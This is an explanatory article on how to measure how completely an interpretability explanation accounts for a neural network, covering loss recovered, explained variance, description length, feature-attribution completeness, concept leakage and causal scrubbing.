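# Measuring how completely an explanation explains a neural network: loss recovered, explained variance, description length and surprise accounting

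## What it means to leave part of a network unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network does it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared finding that explanation to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

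Here, an *explanation* is a simplified account of a network, precise enough to predict or replace part of what the network does. Explanations are nearly always partial. One may identify the few components that account for most of the network's behavior on one kind of sentence, or list many topics that one layer responds to, and still miss some of the computation. The *unexplained residual* is whatever the explanation leaves out. Depending on the method, it may be a vector of errors, a drop in performance, slack in a mathematical bound, or a number of bits.

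How much the unexplained part of a network matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A partial explanation may meet this demanding standard on some inputs but not others, so it helps to quantify how complete the explanation is.

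### A transformer and its loss

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has two parts. Attention heads first move information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, using many simple units called neurons.

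Every part reads from the running vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream is unrelated to the unexplained residual. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, including the residual stream. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

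At the top of the stack, the model uses the last vector to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *next-token loss*, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all positions in a test text. Lower is better. This loss is still the standard measure of a language model that has just finished its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used it, under the name log-perplexity, to compare 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text. Prediction and compression are connected through the idea of surprise.

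### Surprise, in bits

An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads has probability 1/2, so it carries one bit. A one-in-a-thousand event carries just under ten bits, about as much as ten heads in a row, and a certain event carries none. Taking the logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add, because their probabilities multiply.

The same quantity is also a message length. If a sender and a receiver agree on the probabilities beforehand, the best code uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so more likely events get shorter codewords. The higher the probability a model assigns to what actually happens, the fewer bits it takes to record it.

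The next-token loss is the average surprise per token. Papers usually give it in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss of 3.96 nats, or 5.7 bits, for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. An event with a probability of about one in 52 has the same surprise. Google's larger Gemma-2-9B has a loss of 2.88 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 18. The comparison is only rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

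### Features, circuits and the sparse autoencoder

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Neurons are a poor choice of parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common guess about the reason is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active.

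In this literature, a *feature* is usually a direction in activation space that represents something in the input. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions early examples that responded to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers. It also distinguishes the feature, a number the model computes, from the concept, the description a person attaches to it. This distinction matters because a description of a real feature can be wrong. A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. A mechanistic explanation typically names some features and describes the circuit that computes them and uses them to produce the output.

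The most common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, produces a list $z$ with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) The dictionary normally has many more features than $x$ has dimensions, but on any one token nearly all the entries in $z$ are zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in $z$, then adds the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

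Researchers train the SAE to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping $z$ sparse. They enforce sparsity either by penalizing the size of the entries of $z$ or by keeping only the $K$ largest. Allowing fewer active features makes the list of features easier to read but generally makes the reconstruction worse.

The SAE's error vector is $e = x - \hat{x}$, the difference between the original activation $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Some researchers include this vector as an "error node" in their circuit diagrams so that the reconstruction and the error add up exactly to the original activation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this node holds everything in the activation that the SAE missed, and that labelling it does not explain it.

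### Replace a part, then see what changed

Explained variance is the simpler of the two standard scores for an SAE. It compares the size of the error vectors with how much the activations vary in the first place:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the test data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Answering with the average vector every time, whatever the input, scores 0. If the activations lie at a mean squared distance of 100 from their average, say, and the reconstructions at a mean squared distance of 8 from the activations, the explained variance is 0.92.

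This covers only the vector, not what the rest of the network does with it. To find that out, researchers intervene by overwriting some of the model's activations partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue from there. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model runs on "the capital of France is" with activations pasted in from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the pasted activations carried the information about which country it was. They need not have carried the information that the answer should be a city, since both prompts have that in common.

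To test an explanation, one pastes in what the explanation predicts that the activations should be. If the explanation has captured everything that matters at that point, the model should go on behaving as before. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spells out the procedure for an SAE, which takes three runs on the same text:

1. Run the model untouched and record its loss.
2. Run it again with the residual stream at one layer set to all zeros, and record the loss.
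3. Run it a third time with the SAE's reconstruction in that place, and record the loss.

The researchers did this on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, none of which they had used to train the SAE. The damaged run in step 2 is there because a rise in loss means little without something to compare it with. It marks the point at which one agrees to count nothing as explained. *Loss recovered* is the share of the distance between the damaged model and the intact one that the explanation makes up:

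$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement did not raise the loss, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as the deliberate damage did. The score is negative if the replacement raised the loss more than that. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, putting a standard SAE's reconstructions into GPT-2 raised the loss by about 0.08 nats, from 3.96 to 4.04. Suppose that zeroing the same activations would raise it to 9 nats (an invented figure). Zeroing would then add about 5.04 nats, compared with 0.08 for the SAE, so loss recovered would be 1 − 0.08/5.04, or about 98%.

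Papers often report the two scores together, as *Aligned Training* (2026) does.

The damaged version of the model is the *ablation baseline*, and choosing one takes some thought. A transformer has no natural "off" value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so whoever removes a component has to write something in its place. Researchers commonly use one of three replacements:

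- Zero ablation sets the activations to zero.
- Mean ablation sets them to their average over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies them from a run of the model on a different input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, though it may sound neutral. The average activation resembles what later layers usually receive, and a resampled activation is one the model produced on a different text.

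The same method can be reversed to test circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the components inside the proposed circuit running and replaces everything outside it with averages. It then measures how much of the behaviour survives, using a ratio of the same form as loss recovered.

### Charging for the explanation itself

Neither score depends on the explanation's length. An "explanation" that copied every activation exactly would score perfectly on both without helping anyone understand the network. One way to address this is to count the explanation's length against it, in the same units as its errors.

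The idea comes from statistics, where it goes by the name of minimum description length. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its simplest form, the *two-part code*. To describe some data $D$, first state a hypothesis $H$, then state the data with the help of that hypothesis, which in practice means stating only what the hypothesis gets wrong. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total smallest:

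$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

Here $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, $L(D \mid H)$ is the surprise of the data under it, $\log_2(1/P(D \mid H))$.

Grünwald's main example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state, but if the points do not lie near a line, the corrections are long. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and needs no corrections, but its coefficients take many bits to state. The total is normally shortest for a fairly simple curve that leaves small errors.

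A large residual can mean that an explanation missed something, or that there was no further pattern to find. Three strings of 10,000 binary digits, also from Grünwald, illustrate what can be left over. The first is the pattern 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program prints with nothing left to correct. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no description of it is much shorter than the string itself. The third is also random, but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. Stating that proportion takes around 14 bits. Given the proportion, each 0 takes about 0.32 bits and each 1 about 2.32, so the string takes some 7,220 more bits, compared with 10,000 without the hypothesis. That remainder is large, but if the digits are otherwise random, it contains no further pattern.

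For a neural network, the hypothesis is the explanation, and the data are the network's activations or behaviour. Surprise accounting, a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, also adds up the two parts in bits. Any such sum depends on the code used to write down hypotheses. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the result risks being arbitrary without some principle for choosing the code.

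### The leftover part

Researchers have not agreed on how to choose among these measures. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for the faithfulness and completeness of explanations as one of the field's open challenges, and says that this lack makes the explanations less reliable.

An incomplete explanation is good enough for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know roughly how a model does addition can leave a few per cent unexplained. The residual matters more when the explanation is supposed to support a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim covers the whole network, including the residual. The residual might be noise or many small, unimportant details, but it might also contain a mechanism that runs on very few inputs and so barely affects an average over ordinary text. A score of 98% is compatible with all of these possibilities.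 Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation therefore needs to know how to measure what it leaves out and what kinds of computation the residual could contain.

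## Completeness in input attribution and concept explanations

In *feature attribution*, an explanation gives each part of one input (such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table) a share of the credit for the network's output. Many researchers require the shares to sum exactly to the quantity they want to explain, and call this requirement *completeness*. Some attribution methods are designed to meet it, so their explanations leave no residual. These explanations can still reveal very little about the network, so completeness in this sense does not measure how much one has understood.

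### Integrated gradients

Assigning credit by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with an input, can miss an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0.

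Their own method, *integrated gradients*, collects the gradient along a whole path. One first picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. One then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

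Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, equal to the whole change in output.

The same thing happens for any number of inputs, as long as the network is differentiable almost everywhere:

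$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property, called the completeness axiom, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradients along a path gives the total change between its ends. It is also a useful check in practice, because a computer approximates the integral by a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the error is larger, one adds more points.

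Completeness is an older idea than neural networks. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that economists call it efficiency when they divide the cost of a project among its participants. The best-known rule with this property is the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching on the features one at a time. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies this rule to machine-learning models.

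Two other methods work backwards through the network. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and its "summation-to-delta" rule makes the contributions add up to the change in output. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output score one layer at a time, and its conservation rule keeps the total constant. All of these properties constrain a sum, so they differ from the completeness of a circuit, which depends on the components it includes.

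### Different shares with the same total

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). The path from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this average by the change in $x_1$, which is 2, gives $x_1$ a share of 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ averages 1 and $x_2$ changes by 3, so $x_2$ also gets 3, and the shares sum to 6.

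From the baseline (1, 1), the gradient for $x_1$ averages 2 over a distance of 1, and the gradient for $x_2$ averages 1.5 over a distance of 2. The shares are now 2 and 3, which sum to the output of 6 minus the baseline output of 1. Both attributions are complete, but the two inputs have equal shares in the first, while the share of $x_2$ is 1.5 times that of $x_1$ in the second.

The Shapley value gives the same shares here and makes their origin easier to see. Starting at (1, 1), raising $x_1$ alone adds 1 and raising $x_2$ alone adds 2. Raising both adds 2 more than the sum of these, because the inputs interact. The Shapley value splits every such interaction equally among the features involved, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) explains, so each input gets 1 of the extra 2.

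The completeness axiom does not require an equal split. With the baseline (0, 0), attributing all 6 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$ satisfies it, and so does attributing 100 to $x_1$ and −94 to $x_2$. Integrating gradients along a path can produce the first of these splits. Suppose the path first raises $x_2$ to 3 while $x_1$ stays at 0. The output does not change until $x_1$ then rises from 0 to 2, so $x_1$ receives all 6. Raising $x_1$ first gives all 6 to $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrating gradients along any path gives a complete attribution.

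Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Researchers later found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims, so *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions that single out the method. Symmetry does not always determine the attribution. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over both orders of changing the inputs gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

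None of the splits shows how a network multiplies, either. It might compute the product directly, look it up in a table, or use the identity $x_1x_2 = \tfrac12[(x_1+x_2)^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2]$. Integrated gradients would give the same shares in all three cases. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property, *implementation invariance*, a virtue and criticize DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation for lacking it. It is a virtue for finding out which inputs mattered, but an explanation of the mechanism must change when the mechanism does. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in the conclusion of their 2017 paper that the method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the network's logic.

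*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes completeness as a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture. The sum of the attributions therefore cannot be used to score how complete an explanation is. Integrated-gradients attributions add up to the correct total for every network, even one that nobody understands, whereas loss recovered can be low when an explanation is bad.

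Shapley methods also require choosing how to define the model's output when some features are missing. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and never reads $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. Take an input where both are 1. Filling in missing features with values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the known features, gives $x_1$ a share of 1 and $x_2$ a share of 0. If the missing features are instead inferred from the known ones, $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, and each gets 1/2. The shares sum to the correct total of 1 in both cases. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that what a zero Shapley value means depends entirely on this choice. Disagreements of this kind are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below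 0.5.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine how far the usual axioms determine an attribution method. They combine completeness with two other conditions: a feature that never affects the output gets no credit, and the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. For smooth models, every method that meets all three equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a mild continuity condition, the model's curvature bounds that remainder, so the axioms leave little freedom for nearly linear models and much more for strongly curved ones.

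They conclude that completeness is too restrictive and drop it. In one version of their replacement, a feature's score is the output averaged over all values of the other features. For the product $x_1x_2$ with inputs between 0 and 1, each input at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25, so the total is twice the actual output. The scores still give information about the function, but they can't be read as shares of its output.

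### Whether attributions help anyone predict the network

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim published in PNAS in 2024, shows that any complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result assumes that the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

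For example, take a single input with baseline 0 and value 1, and compare $f(x)=x$ with $g(x)=3x-2x^2$. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A user who sees only the attribution must predict the same effect for both functions, and so will be wrong about one of them, which is no better than guessing at random.

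The problem remains when a model has more inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that when a model depends on only one of its inputs, completeness and the no-credit rule allow only one attribution. Linearity extends this result to sums of such models, so the same ambiguous pair can be part of a larger function. The construction needs some distance between the baseline and the input, because the two functions must behave differently near the input but agree at both points.

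This is a worst-case result. It shows that the method fails on some models in the class, but not that attributions mislead on every trained network. The PNAS paper proposes stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example above, one evaluation at 1.01 is enough, because $f$ gives 1.01 and $g$ gives about 0.99.

Defenders of attribution tend to argue from practice. In Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, the statistician Christoph Molnar criticizes "explainability perfectionism", arguing that a scenario in which a method misleads is no reason to abandon it if it does more good than harm overall. He does not discuss the theorem, but his argument bears on it. He notes that for a linear model, SHAP values are the coefficient times the feature's value, minus the average effect, and that for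 additive models they follow the fitted curves. In his experience different methods usually give a coherent picture, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. His clearest cases are models without interactions, where there is no dispute about how to divide the credit, and he grants that interpretation gets trickier once features interact.

Attribution has helped people find flaws in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the atom features with the atom-pair features. The attributions helped the researchers find this flaw, but they did not explain the network.

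*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines when an attribution is informative. It starts with the set of functions the model could be, given prior knowledge and the model's prediction on one input. An explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but become informative when the trees are shallow. Gradient explanations become informative when the model has small gradients and little curvature. A developer can also enrich an explanation by attesting that it holds throughout a region around the input. The attribution therefore needs a supporting claim about the rest of the function, which the theorem's ambiguous pairs lack.

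Another repair is to credit groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and then a positive result for grouped attributions. In the product example, a grouped attribution would credit 6 to the pair without splitting it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, although "complete" there means that the ranking orders every pair.

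*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps individual scores but changes the rule for missing features, and concludes that the corrected scores are safe to use. Marques-Silva (2026) later presented another correction, nuSHAP, in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. These corrections may well produce better scores, but they do not make the total evidence of understanding.

### Scoring a set of concepts

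Even a trustworthy map of important pixels shows only which parts of an image influence a network's decision, not what the network detects there. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that attribution maps were useful to people in two of three test cases but not on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and suggests that this limitation is the main reason. Concept explanations try to address it by describing a network's decisions in terms of things like grass, stripes or hostile phrases, which raises the question of whether the list of concepts is long enough.

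Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned that question into a score that can actually come out low. They cut the network in two at some layer. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, $h$, turns activations into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. The score is computed in four steps:

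1. For each part of the input, such as an image patch, measure how strongly its activation points in each concept's direction, and set weak matches to zero.
2. Discard the activations and keep only these concept scores, $v(x)$.
3. Train a decoder $g$ to turn the concept scores back into activations that $h$ can use.
4. Run $h$ on the result and record how often it predicts the correct label.

With $a$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the *concept completeness score* is

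$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy of } h(g(v(x))) - a}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - a}.$$

The completeness score for concept explanations has the same form as loss recovered, but uses accuracy instead of loss and random guessing instead of the ablation baseline. A score of 1 means predictions made from the concepts are as accurate as the network's own.

The score can jump when a single concept is added. Yeh and colleagues consider a network that reports whether an odd number of $m$ independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Someone who knows whether each of $m-1$ concepts is present can still only guess the output, so $m-1$ concepts score 0 and all $m$ score 1. A low score therefore does not imply that most of the concepts are missing.

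*ConceptSHAP* divides the score among the concepts using the Shapley value, with $\eta$ as the quantity to share out. Each concept's share is the amount it raises the score when added, averaged over every order of adding the concepts. In the odd-number example every concept gets $1/m$, even though no concept raises the score unless all the others are present. By the efficiency axiom, the shares must sum to the completeness of the full set.

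Their method searches for concepts that score high on completeness and also look coherent. Their first experiment used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty graduate students viewed image patches typical of each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common, with eight students testing each method. The students identified all five relevant shapes from the new method's concepts, compared with averages of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.8 for k-means clustering and 3.0 for ACE, an earlier concept-discovery method. This is good evidence that the search works when a short, correct list of concepts exists.

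They then turned to real data. From photographs of 50 animal classes, which the network classified with 90% accuracy, they extracted 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. One of these responded to grass and mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. On film reviews, just four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. If chance is 50%, the concepts supported an accuracy of about 88.8%. The ConceptSHAP values were 0.280 and 0.306 for the two mostly negative concepts, and 0.174 and 0.141 for the two mostly positive ones. These add up to 0.901, not 0.97, and the paper does not explain the gap.

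As a further check, the researchers appended phrases typical of one concept at a time to every test review. The network's average score, originally 0.516, moved in the expected direction each time, falling to 0.103 and 0.364 for the negative concepts and rising to 0.594 and 0.678 for the positive ones. But phrases like "wasting my time" should lower the score of any working sentiment classifier, whether or not it uses these four concepts internally, so the check is fairly easy to pass.

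Even when $\eta$ is high, the network can also disagree with the decoder that predicts from the concepts, because the formula compares the decoder's predictions with the correct labels rather than with the network's predictions. If the network and the decoder are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs, and $\eta$ is still 1.

The decoder is a bigger worry. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units and kept the original $h$ after it so that the score would depend on the network under study. This constrains the decoder only loosely, because a sufficiently flexible decoder can compute the label itself and then produce whatever activations make $h$ output it. The decoder also receives a number for every concept in every part of the input, so 50 concepts on an image divided into 49 regions give it 2,450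 numbers. Some of those numbers may carry information that the concepts' names do not describe.

### Leakage

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a set of human-labelled concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts. Because the true concept values are available, researchers can check whether the predicted values carry extra information, which is called *concept leakage*. For example, a bird classifier with the true-or-false concept "black wings" might output 0.81 for crows and 0.84 for ravens. Both outputs count as "true", but the later layers can use the difference to tell the species apart.

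*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the maximum achievable from the true concepts. Leakage can inflate a completeness score. For example, if a network is 90% accurate, chance is 50%, and the true concepts support at most 80%, completeness without leakage is at most (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. If leaked information lets the decoder reach 90%, the score rises to 1, even though the true concepts still leave a quarter of the network's above-chance accuracy unexplained.

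*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives a definition in terms of information:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Here $y$ is the label, $c$ the true concepts and $\hat c$ the predicted ones. $H$ is the average surprise that remains about the label after learning the quantities to the right of the bar. The difference is therefore how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true ones, and it is zero when there is no leakage.

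*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two related scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with its true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four kinds of model, in a single training run of each:

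| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model's leakage was nearly twice that of the standard model. It represents each concept by a whole vector, which leaves more room for extra information. The energy-based model's concepts leaked the least, almost nothing, but this is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Each model was run only once, so the exact ordering may not be stable.

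*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) examines a similar problem in models with a side channel, an extra path to the answer that has no human-readable meaning. If the side channel carries only information that the concepts also contain, a concept completeness score can equal 1 even though the model relies on the side channel. The paper proposes measuring how much the model uses the side channel instead of how much new information the channel holds.

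### Closing the leaks

The crudest fix is to round each predicted concept to yes or no before passing it to the rest of the network. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on how much information can get through. In the bird example, 0.81 and 0.84 both become 1, so the difference between them is lost. Four yes-or-no concepts for a whole input would give a decoder only 16 possible patterns. Even with rounding, a network can pass on the species through systematic errors, e.g. by predicting that ravens don't have black wings.

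Another option is to restrict how the model may reason from concepts to answers. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* specifies which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the label, and reports less leakage as a result. It also describes how leakage can show up as a drop in accuracy when a person replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct values, because the correction removes extra information the model relied on. Such corrections should generally help a model that uses the concepts as labelled.

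Leakage may also occur because the network has too few concepts to represent everything the task requires, so it encodes the missing information in the labelled concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes this explanation and a proposed remedy, which is to add unlabelled concepts that can hold the extra information and make the unexplained residual a visible part of the model.

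In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built an 8-billion-parameter language model on a similar principle. Their company, Guide Labs, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model's final step, a concept module splits the internal vector into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. These contributions add up exactly to the model's score for each possible next token. The module takes up 4% of the parameters. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation.

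Completeness again holds by construction, so the exact sum doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands. The share of a prediction that goes through the concepts rather than the residual is more useful, and Madsen and colleagues report that this share grows with more training compute. It is still an upper limit on what the labels explain, because a labelled concept in a language model can leak information that its label doesn't describe, just as it can in a bird classifier.

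## Causal scrubbing: loss recovered on a parenthesis checker and on induction heads

A high concept completeness score means that a set of concepts carries enough information to predict a network's answers, but not that the network reaches those answers by the steps an explanation describes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed testing those steps by making every replacement of activations that would be harmless if the explanation were true, then measuring how much of the network's performance remains.

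Few researchers use causal scrubbing today, but it is still one of the strictest tests applied to mechanistic explanations. It exposed gaps in explanations that had looked convincing. Its inventors were still unsure what a figure like "72% of the loss recovered" means.

### Which activations may be swapped

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing matches parts of the network to steps in a simpler, human-readable computation. In an example from Redwood Research, a small network receives three numbers. One hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether at least one of these is true. In this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't affect the output.

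If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. One can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. One can also replace C's activation with its activation on any other input. The test makes as many of these swaps as possible at the same time:

1. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
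2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, draw a random input that gives the same value for the matching human-readable step.
3. For the parts that don't matter under the hypothesis, draw an input with no restriction.
4. Treat each newly drawn input as the reference for the parts that feed into that step, and continue until the beginning of the network.
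5. Combine all these activations, and compute the loss against the correct answer for the original reference input.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference inputs. If the hypothesis is true, it should be about the same as the intact network's loss.

The swaps are resample ablations, which Redwood Research preferred to zeros or averages because an "unimportant" part may still need to produce activations in its usual range, even if they carry no relevant information about the current input. Zeroing can also hide a part's importance. If a network had learned to use a backup component whenever its main one outputs zero, zeroing the main component would do little damage, even though the network normally relies on it.

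### The parenthesis checker

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied the method to a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like `(()())`, or unbalanced, like `())(`. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. It was 99.99% accurate on random strings, about 26% of which were balanced.

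A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The *count test* requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- The *depth test* reads from right to left, adding one for each `)` and subtracting one for each `(`. The running total must never fall below zero.

The string `())(` passes the count test but fails the depth test, because its last symbol takes the total to −1. The string `()))` passes the depth test but fails the count test. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two of the network's heads applied the count test and another applied the depth test.

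Suppose the reference string is `(())`. Under this hypothesis, the count heads can run on `())(` and the depth head on `()))`, while everything else runs on a random string. Neither replacement is balanced, but each passes the test its head is supposed to apply, so the network should still output "balanced".

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
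| Count heads and depth head apply their tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the string starts with `(` | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the depth head's input explained position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a more accurate account of that input | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Detailed accounts of all three heads combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

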